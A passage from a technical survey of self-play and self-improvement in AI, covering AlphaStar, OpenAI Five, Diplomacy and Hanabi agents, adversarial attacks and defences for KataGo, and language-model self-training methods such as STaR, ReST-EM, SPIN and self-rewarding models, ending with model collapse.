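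After 44 days of training, AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster level on the game's official server with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with one race to find out which parts mattered. In the ratings below, a program that never acts has an Elo of 0, and the strongest built-in opponent in the comparison has 603.

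| Part varied | Training set-up | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | None | 149 |
| | Imitation only | 936 |
| | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| | The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| | The same, with human build orders to follow | 1,540 |
| Opponents | All past versions equally | 1,143 |
| | Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 |
| | Latest version only | 1,519 |
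| | Latest version and hardest past versions | 1,540 |
| League | Main agents only | 1,540 |
| | With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| | With main and league exploiters | 1,824 |

Human data made by far the largest difference. Without it, the program was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which is rated 418. This was the opposite of the result in Go, where AlphaGo Zero had done better without human games. However, these experiments were short, and in a much longer run the program might have discovered some of what the recordings supplied.

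The choice of training opponents had a less obvious effect. Pure self-play, in which the program plays only its latest version, gave almost the same Elo as the best mixture of opponents and a much higher one than fictitious play. But Elo reflects average strength, and the program trained by pure self-play could no longer reliably beat some of its earlier versions, as the rock-paper-scissors example would predict. Vinyals and colleagues recorded each program's worst win rate against any of its past versions, which averaged 46% over training for pure self-play and 71% for the mixture.

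Adding exploiters raised the rating by another 284 points and made the league much harder to exploit. In the full run, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. Training in the league had therefore eliminated nearly all cycles among the main agents, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

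It is unclear whether people could have found further weaknesses in AlphaStar. It played online under anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know what they were facing and could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that this evaluation does not directly measure how well the program would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a program for the five-against-five team game Dota 2, learned without recordings of human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in 20%. Training ran for ten months. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none.

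People supplied knowledge in other ways. A Dota game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the program makes about 20,000 decisions, so it is hard to tell from the final win or loss which of them were good. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used their knowledge of the game to write a reward that also counted events such as collecting resources and the deaths of characters. They subtracted the opposing team's reward, so that the two sides could not both score well by avoiding a fight. They call the extra signals important for successful training. They also wrote scripts to decide which items to buy, and limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters.

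OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days, to see whether inventive players could find a reliable way to beat it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99% if the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned are excluded. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games. This was a harder test than AlphaStar's because the players knew they were facing a program, though four days is not long to search for a weakness. The report does not compare this training run with one that used only the latest version as an opponent, so it does not show how much the older opponents contributed.

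### Diplomacy and the problem of other people

StarCraft and Dota have two sides, so an equilibrium strategy is at least safe against any opponent. Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power around the First World War. They all write their orders at the same time, and units can support each other's attacks, so success depends on what neighbours are likely to do. In the no-press version, players cannot talk to each other.

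Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA for this game without human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, far too many to examine, so one network proposes a small set of candidates for each player and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. The program calculates an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, plays it, and trains both networks on the result. It also tries small changes to good orders, because random orders are almost never useful. In one position in the paper, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders would dislodge a vital French unit, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million attempts.

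DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant, France against Austria, which fits the proof that an idealised form of its algorithm converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. There is no such proof for seven players, and the results there depended on who the other players were. A single program built on human data did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA underperformed when it played with six programs built on human data.

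Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the game has several equilibria and that self-play reached one incompatible with human habits. Weakness alone would not explain why DORA's copies did so well against an outsider. But the opponents were programs that imitated people, so the result is only indirect evidence about games with people. The result also does not apply to every game with many players, because similar methods had worked well in six-player poker.

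*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. Training started from a policy that imitated human players, and that policy stayed fixed as an anchor. Each decision balanced expected value against closeness to the anchor, with a number λ setting the balance. For a single decision with known values *Q(a)* and human probabilities τ(a), the best compromise has the form

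$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer move is worth 0.2 more. The program plays the rarer move 12% of the time with λ = 1, 45% of the time with λ = 0.1, and nearly always with λ = 0.02. Training used a range of λ, so the program trained against both human-like and more optimised play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games.

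### Private conventions in Hanabi

The same problem is easier to see in Hanabi, a card game in which all players are on one team. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team has a limited number of hints about the colours and numbers of one another's cards. Strong teams give hints a second meaning. For example, two copies of a program might settle on the rule that a hint about red means "play your oldest card". Nothing in the game connects red with the oldest card, but the rule works very well as long as both players follow it.

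Training rewards any such code that raises the team's score, and different runs settle on different codes. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues at Facebook reported that programs trained by self-play scored close to the maximum of 25 with their usual partners but only a few points with partners from separate runs of the same method. To discourage arbitrary codes, they trained programs with partners that saw the colours relabelled at random. A rule tied to a particular colour then fails in training, so the programs have to find rules that another player could arrive at independently. This greatly improved scores between separately trained programs.

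In Hanabi the game's scoring is an exact verifier, and self-play does maximise the score. But that score only measures how well the program plays with copies of itself. The training loop contains no information about how well it will play with people unless the designers add it.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go seems to avoid all of these difficulties because it has two players, no hidden information and no partners, and because strong Go programs sit near the upper end of the spinning top, where cycles should be rare. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero did.

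They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, since its own network would have predicted a different player's moves poorly. It began with random parameters and faced successively stronger versions of KataGo that searched more and more positions.

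The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this strategy with a hard-coded rule and trained another adversary.

The second adversary won by playing actual Go, using an unusual strategy. It induced KataGo to surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until the adversary could capture the whole ring. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, yet it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, so more search did not eliminate the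 weakness. Human experts learned the strategy and, without computer help, used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

Amateurs nevertheless beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the view that play becomes transitive at high skill. The cycle is consistent with the proofs about spinning tops, which allow weak strategies to have peculiar results. But it exposes a gap in the accompanying experiments, because Czarnecki and colleagues mostly sampled general-purpose search programs and included none trained to defeat a particular opponent.

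### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of these defences. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games started from positions typical of the attack, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But after Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned that adversary against the defended program, its win rate rose from 0% back up to 92%. The fine-tuning used 8% as much compute as the defence had. Another adversary exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

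For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with under 5% of the defender's compute, still won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. That is more search than KataGo normally needs to be superhuman.

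The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might be at fault, because it could learn to judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings. The transformer program reached the level of top human players but still lost to the same kind of attack.

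The table gives results for ring attacks. The adversaries differ from row to row, so the win rates cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
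| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The adversary that won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096, and further training did not help it. A different adversary, with 26% of the defender's compute, won 42% at the highest setting. Attacks needed more compute, but in every case Tseng and colleagues found one that worked and that a person could easily have answered.

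### Was self-play to blame?

After the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way has little incentive to explore unusual play. If both copies misjudge rings, neither will try to exploit the error, so no game is lost because of it. The result of each game is an exact external signal, but it corrects only errors that one of the players exploits.

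They suggest this cautiously, and the evidence is indirect. Every program they attacked had learned by self-play, so they had no equally strong program trained another way for comparison. They acknowledge that the weakness might instead come from deep learning in general, and that a much deeper transformer or another design might not have it.

Their defences also suggest that self-play is not the whole explanation. The defended programs had encountered rings many times in training, and those in the nine-round experiment had played adversaries that built rings on purpose. They still failed against variants that look almost the same to a human player. A narrow range of opponents can explain how the weakness arose, but its persistence suggests that the networks also generalise poorly from the examples they get.

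Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks. This would require finding attacks with less compute, since those in their nine-round experiment used 18 times as much compute as the defence. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that maintain a population of strategies, as AlphaStar's league did, or that aim directly at an equilibrium, as DeepMind's DeepNash did for the hidden-information board game Stratego. They did not test either kind of method in Go.

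## Language models fine-tuned on their own selected answers (from 2022)

Most language tasks, such as explaining a sum or drafting an email, have no opponent and so don't produce the wins and losses that corrected AlphaGo Zero. From 2022, researchers instead had a model write answers, kept those that passed a filter, and fine-tuned on them to produce the next model. The methods differ mainly in the filter, which ranges from an answer key to the model's own evaluation of its answers.

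### STaR and the answer key

Language models solve hard problems more often if they write out intermediate steps first, but few datasets contain such reasoning. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write its own reasoning for questions with known answers. The model saw a few worked examples, typically ten, then wrote some reasoning and an answer to each question. If the answer was correct, they added the reasoning to the training set. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on this set, had the new model attempt the questions again, and repeated the process until performance levelled off.

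A question that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training set, so the loop stops when the model solves no new ones. To get further, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning as if it had never been shown the answer.

GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of STaR with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%. Without hints, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter.

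The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, which has five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

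On CommonsenseQA, this method nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large and scored 73.0%. It did much less well on GSM8K. After 36 rounds without hints and another 10 with them, the training set covered only 28.7% of the problems, and hints accounted for 0.5 percentage points of that.

Checking answers against a key does not catch bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and with five choices a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied answers instead of giving hints, but the resulting models were worse because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026) finds that STaR-style training often also harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

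### Self-Instruct and the missing answer key

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write both the tasks and the answers, without an answer key. They started with 175 tasks written by people. Each prompt contained eight tasks, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier. GPT-3 continued the list with new tasks, then wrote inputs and answers for them. A filter removed malformed output and instructions that closely resembled existing ones, but it did not check whether answers were correct. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 once on the resulting 52,445 instructions.

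Fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples it had generated raised its score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. Yet when one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples, only 54% were valid in every part.

Training on such flawed data could help this much because GPT-3 had barely followed instructions before. It usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. A wrong answer in the right format can still teach a model to attempt the task and then stop. The gains also levelled off early, after some hundreds of instructions on the 119 tasks and after about 16,000 when people rated answers to more practical requests, as one would expect if the model was mostly learning a format. When Wang and colleagues replaced the generated answers with ones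 from a newer InstructGPT, the human-rated result improved by 10%, so the quality of GPT-3's own answers had limited it.

Self-Instruct is a borderline case of self-improvement because it ran for a single round, while Yang and colleagues require a repeated process in which each round builds on the last. Some of its successors did not train on their own answers. Stanford's Alpaca used the method to generate questions but took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023).

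### ReST and ReST-EM

In 2023 Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) and applied it to machine translation. They had the model generate a batch of outputs, scored them with a reward function, and fine-tuned the model on the outputs above a minimum score. They repeated the fine-tuning several times on the same batch, raising the minimum each time. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues simplified the method for problems whose answers are either right or wrong, and called their version ReST-EM.

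ReST-EM fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models on their own solutions to 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and, separately, 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem. Correct solutions, identified using an answer key or test cases, went into the training set, with at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Like STaR, ReST-EM fine-tuned the original model each time. Continuing from the latest model, as ReST had, worked about as well on APPS but transferred less well to HumanEval, a different programming test.

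Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest. The largest model's accuracy was 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and performance fell in the second even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only about a third as many training problems.

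Singh and colleagues also found that the model's own solutions were better training material than human ones, even when they compared the two on the same 5,000 or so problems, with one solution each. They suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. But people had to supply the problems and the means of checking the answers, and Singh and colleagues list both requirements as limitations.

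### What one ideal round does

A short derivation explains why these loops can improve quickly and then stall. Suppose a model answers question *x* with answer *y* with probability *p(y|x)*, and the filter keeps that answer with probability *r(x,y)*. The probability that a given attempt produces *y* and passes the filter is the product of the two. Dividing by the total probability of passing gives the share of *y* among the kept answers. Fine-tuning maximises the average log-probability of the kept answers, which is highest when the model's distribution equals theirs. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, the new model is therefore

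$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, r(x,y')}.$$

Singh and colleagues derive the same rule from expectation-maximisation (the "EM" in their method's name), a standard statistical method. Here, expectation-maximisation alternates between reweighting the answers by reward and fitting the model to the reweighted answers.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers to a problem with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, and is wrong the rest of the time. An exact verifier assigns *r* = 1 to correct answers and *r* = 0 to wrong ones, so after one round the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Every answer the model gives now passes, so the next round changes nothing. The two correct answers keep their ratio of three to one, even if the more common one is a lucky guess based on bad reasoning. A correct answer that started with probability zero stays at zero.

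Under this formula, a problem yields no further gain after one round. Later rounds can raise accuracy only if training on some problems helps with others. The formula does not describe this effect, but it occurs in real networks because they use the same parameters for every problem. This is presumably why GPT-J's addition improved in stages. Once it could add shorter numbers, it sometimes got longer sums right, and the filter could keep those correct answers. If practice on other problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from 0.0001 to 0.05, the chance that 32 samples include a correct solution rises from 0.3% to 81%.

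### When the verifier makes mistakes

The effect of an imperfect verifier depends on whether it repeats its mistakes. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 20 correct and 8 wrong, so the new model's accuracy is 20/28, or 71%.

If the errors are random at each check, the second round again removes nine tenths of the wrong answers. Accuracy rises to 0.714 / (0.714 + 0.0286), or 96%, and a third round would raise it to 99.6%. In general, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *a/b*, where *a* is the verifier's acceptance rate for correct answers and *b* is its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Here *a/b* is 10, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5 after one round and 25 after two.

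But if the same wrong answers always pass, the second round removes nothing, because the model has learned to produce only answers the verifier accepts. Accuracy then stays at 71% however often the loop repeats. Incomplete test cases and judges with fixed misconceptions cause such errors. Over many rounds, a verifier that makes new mistakes each time can therefore be more useful than one that makes fewer mistakes but repeats them.

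### SPIN and Self-Rewarding Language Models

Two methods from January 2024 trained on comparisons between answers instead of discarding the bad ones. SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, came from Zixiang Chen and colleagues at UCLA and brought back an opponent. In round *t*, the current model *p_t* writes an answer *y′* to a question for which the dataset has a human answer *y*. Training then looks for new parameters θ that minimise the average of

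$$\ell\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right),$$

where ℓ is a decreasing convex function and λ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the new model makes the human answer more likely than the old model did, and the old model's answer less likely. The new model then writes the losing answers for the next round.

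SPIN always treats the human answer as the better one, even when the model's is better, so it can only move the model toward the human data. Once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones, the two terms in the loss cancel on average. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss then cannot fall below ℓ(0), its value if the model stays unchanged, so further training cannot lower it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the performance the method can reach. In their main experiment, the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral 7B rose from about 58 to about 63 over four rounds, with smaller gains each round.

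The method in Self-Rewarding Language Models, by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta, did not have that ceiling because the model judged its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a small set of human examples, some of which showed how to grade answers. The model then wrote new prompts, produced several answers to each and graded them out of five. Training made the best-graded answer more probable relative to the worst. The resulting model produced and graded answers for the next round, so its grading could improve along with its answers.

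On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, the share of answers preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10% for the first model to about 20% for the third. The experiment ended with the third model, so it did not establish where the gains would stop. The benchmark's judge was a language model. Such judges tend to rate longer answers higher, and the answers had become much longer, so some of the improvement may be in style.

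### The generation–verification gap

Self-grading can help only if a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage directly. Let *J(f)* be the average quality of model *f*'s answers, and let *f[w]* be the same model after reweighting its answers by the scores of a verifier *g*. The generation–verification gap is

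$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w]) - J(f).$$

In the example above, the gap is 51 percentage points in the first round. In the second round, it is 25 points if the verifier's errors are random and zero if they repeat. In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. The gap is measured without training, so it separates the value of the model's judgement from side effects of fine-tuning. In one of their experiments, two models gained more from the first round than the gap could explain, because they had also learned the required answer format during fine-tuning.

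Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model judge its own answers. On school and competition mathematics, selecting answers by these judgments barely improved the smallest models' accuracy, although they could solve some of the problems. With some judging prompts, larger models closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score. When asked to grade answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

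The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point at every model size, even for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, the same model solved only 8.8%, but about 26% of the answers it selected were correct. Most smaller models gained nothing on these puzzles, so an easily checked task helps only if the model can do the checking.

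Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on GSM8K with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. They had expected a limit because no new information enters the loop. A stronger verifier would help. Combining three ways of asking the model to check answers also helped. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had a gap of at most 2.5 points with any one method, but 3.7 when answers had to pass all three.

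In a theory that Audrey Huang and colleagues call sharpening, a model improves by concentrating probability on answers it already scores highly. In the simplest version, the score is the model's own probability for the answer. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring and normalising them gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and another round gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. With no outside help, accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is. The later practice of rewarding agreement with a majority vote can also reinforce a wrong answer in this way.

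Sharpening can still be useful, because the trained model can produce in one attempt an answer that the original model would have found only by generating and comparing many. In Strozzi's terms, this is amplification rather than compounding.

### Narrowing and collapse

Concentrating probability can do harm when the model is wrong. In the self-grading experiments of Song and colleagues, pass@k rose with each round at small *k* and fell at large *k*. They suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. In contrast, Singh and colleagues found that training PaLM 2 with ReST-EM improved pass@k at every *k* they tested. ReST-EM filtered answers using real answer keys and test cases, which may explain the difference, though the models and tasks also differed. Researchers later disagreed over whether reinforcement learning also lowers pass@k at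 large *k*.

In 2024, Ting Wu and colleagues named a broader version of this problem self-improvement reversal. They repeatedly trained models by fine-tuning on selected answers, by learning from preferences between answers, or by both in turn. According to Lin's summary in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a rise in pass@1 masked declines in the variety of answers and in performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The models also improved mainly on easier problems.

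Lin's own experiments, published by Meta in June 2026, showed that pass@1 itself can fall. They used Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that updates the model after every batch of answers. The reward was 1 if a program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 training steps, then fell to near zero by step 200.

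That run used a single random seed. For the main experiment, Lin trained the model in ten consecutive runs of 20 steps and repeated the sequence with five seeds. Pass@1 averaged 34% at its peak within a run and 17% at the end of the run. The peak is the highest of up to 20 noisy readings, so some of this drop would appear even if performance had levelled off. After all ten runs, average pass@1 was 11.8%. GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, ended at 20.7% but had almost the same drop within runs.

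Penalising the model for moving away from a reference version did not prevent the collapse. Ending each run three steps after the previous run's peak, and continuing from the best saved version, raised the final average with REINFORCE to 22.2%, though with only three seeds.

The result is surprising because ideal reweighting with a correct verifier can never lower accuracy. That guarantee leaves out the error made in updating the model. Song and colleagues state that the improvement in a round is at least the gap minus this error. Real updates use few samples and change parameters that every problem shares, so the error can exceed the gain. Lin attributes the fall to continued training narrowing the model around brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. But the training runs tracked only pass@1, so they do not show whether a loss of variety caused the fall.

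The size of the damage is also uncertain. On one held-out set of Python problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 25% before training and 12.3% after five consecutive runs. In a second evaluation on Python problems in the same paper, it scored 41.5% after five runs, although a larger untrained model scored about the same in both evaluations. The experiments are good evidence that a reliable verifier does not by itself prevent training collapse, but weak evidence about how often collapse happens or how much ability the model loses.

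## The discovery of model collapse (2023–2024)

STaR and its successors trained models only on answers that had passed some filter, but the model-written text that developers collect from the web may be unfiltered. The preprint *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov and colleagues, May 2023) examined what would happen to future versions of GPT once language models had written much of the text online. It warned of irreversible defects, beginning with the loss of rare content, and introduced the term "model collapse".

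### Three sources of error

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the version that *Nature* published in July 2024, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues attribute the damage to three kinds of error that build up over the generations.

The main error comes from finite samples. Any dataset of limited size will by chance omit some of what the model could have produced, and the next model can't learn what is missing. This error would disappear with unlimited data.

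Limited expressiveness means a model can't represent the true distribution however much data it gets. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks will put a lot of probability in the gap between them. On its own, this error would not grow after the first generation, because the next bell curve could copy the first one exactly.

The remaining error comes from imperfect training, which may miss the best fit even when the model could represent it and the data are unlimited. The errors also interact. A more expressive model can fit the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit more of the noise in its training sample and pass that noise on to later models.

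Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, the model starts to lose the tails of the distribution, where the rare events are. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that is little like the original, often with much less variance. Early collapse is easy to miss because a model can lose many rare cases while its average performance hardly changes.

### How rare events disappear

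Finite samples cause early collapse even if training is perfect. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 and each generation trains on 1,000 samples from the previous model. The probability that a given batch lacks the event is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A model that fits such a batch exactly gives the event probability zero, so the event can't appear in any later batch.

If the event survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. A formula from Suresh and colleagues gives the event about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. An event with probability 0.05, which appears about 50 times per batch, has a chance of over 99.9%.

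Suresh and colleagues found that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. They simulated the process on Wikipedia text with a million tokens per generation, using simple models that predict each word from the few before it. The number of surviving words closely matched their theory.

### How a bell curve narrows

Late collapse is easiest to see with a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Each generation draws *n* samples from the current curve and fits a new one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean $\bar{x}$. Since

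$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \mu)^2 - n(\bar{x} - \mu)^2,$$

and the two terms on the right have expected values *n*σ² and σ², the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \frac{n\sigma^2 - \sigma^2}{n} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2.$$

The variance estimate is slightly too small on average because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With *n* = 100, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so it halves in about 69 generations.

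Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance still tends to zero with probability 1. A simpler process shows how this can happen. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together leave 0.75 of the original variance. After 20 generations, a run with ten of each has 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06 of the variance it started with. A few runs with very large variances keep the average across all runs at its original value.

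In the bell-curve process, the random factors average 1, but their logarithms average just below zero, about −0.0101 for *n* = 100. The logarithms add up over the generations, so by the law of large numbers the variance shrinks toward zero in almost every run. The median run loses half its variance in about 68 generations. Without the correction, this takes about 34, because the bias and the random fluctuations both reduce the variance.

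The centre of the curve also drifts, by a random step with variance σ²/*n* in each generation. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit while the variance tends to zero. The expected distance is an average over runs, dominated by the few in which the variance becomes large. Suresh and colleagues point out that in a single run, the steps shrink along with the variance and the centre settles at a finite value.

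This happens slowly when samples are plentiful, because the number of generations it takes is roughly proportional to *n*. With a million samples per generation, the median run would take about 690,000 generations to lose half its variance. Real models have far more parameters to estimate than a bell curve does, so they may degrade faster. Still, the calculation suggests that finite samples alone don't adequately explain severe damage within ten generations when datasets are large.

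### The experiment with OPT-125M

For their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on these real articles lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each actual token, so a perplexity of 34 corresponds to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

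They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the pre-trained OPT-125M on the artificial data, used that model to write the next dataset, and continued for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times in each of two settings.

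In one setting, later generations trained for five passes over the dataset with no original data, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62. In the other, each generation trained for ten passes and also received a random 10% of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues describe the resulting loss in performance as minor. The original data is the likelier cause of the smaller loss, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because the number of passes also changed.

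Even without original data, the later models remained much better at predicting Wikipedia text than OPT-125M had been before fine-tuning, but the text they generated drifted off topic. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model trained on real articles continued with other churches, though it got the facts wrong. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages. By the ninth generation, the text had moved from architecture to jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

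Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, trained on real data, to score the text that later models generated. More and more of the text was highly probable under the first model, as the theory of lost tails predicts. But a growing number of sequences were ones the first model would almost never have produced. The later models were therefore losing rare text and introducing errors at the same time. To check whether repetition was the cause, they penalised it during generation. The models then produced less suitable continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

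The experiment includes another cause of narrowing that the mathematics leaves out. The models generated text by beam search, which kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. This method favours common phrasing in every generation of models, so some of the loss would probably have occurred even with unlimited data.

### Image models and the cost of quality

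Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues at Rice University (2024) studied this preference for typical output directly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They called the damage Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They criticised the earlier work for neglecting the trade-off between quality and diversity and for only fine-tuning its language models. In their own experiments, they trained image models from scratch in each generation.

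They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces. They also trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, on 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and diversity by recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. They also measured the overall distance between the real and generated images. They compared three loops, which differ in what real data each generation gets.

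| Loop | Training data after the first generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Generated images only | Quality, diversity or both fell |
| Synthetic augmentation | Generated images and the same real images each time | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | Generated images and new real images each time | No continuing decline with enough new real images |

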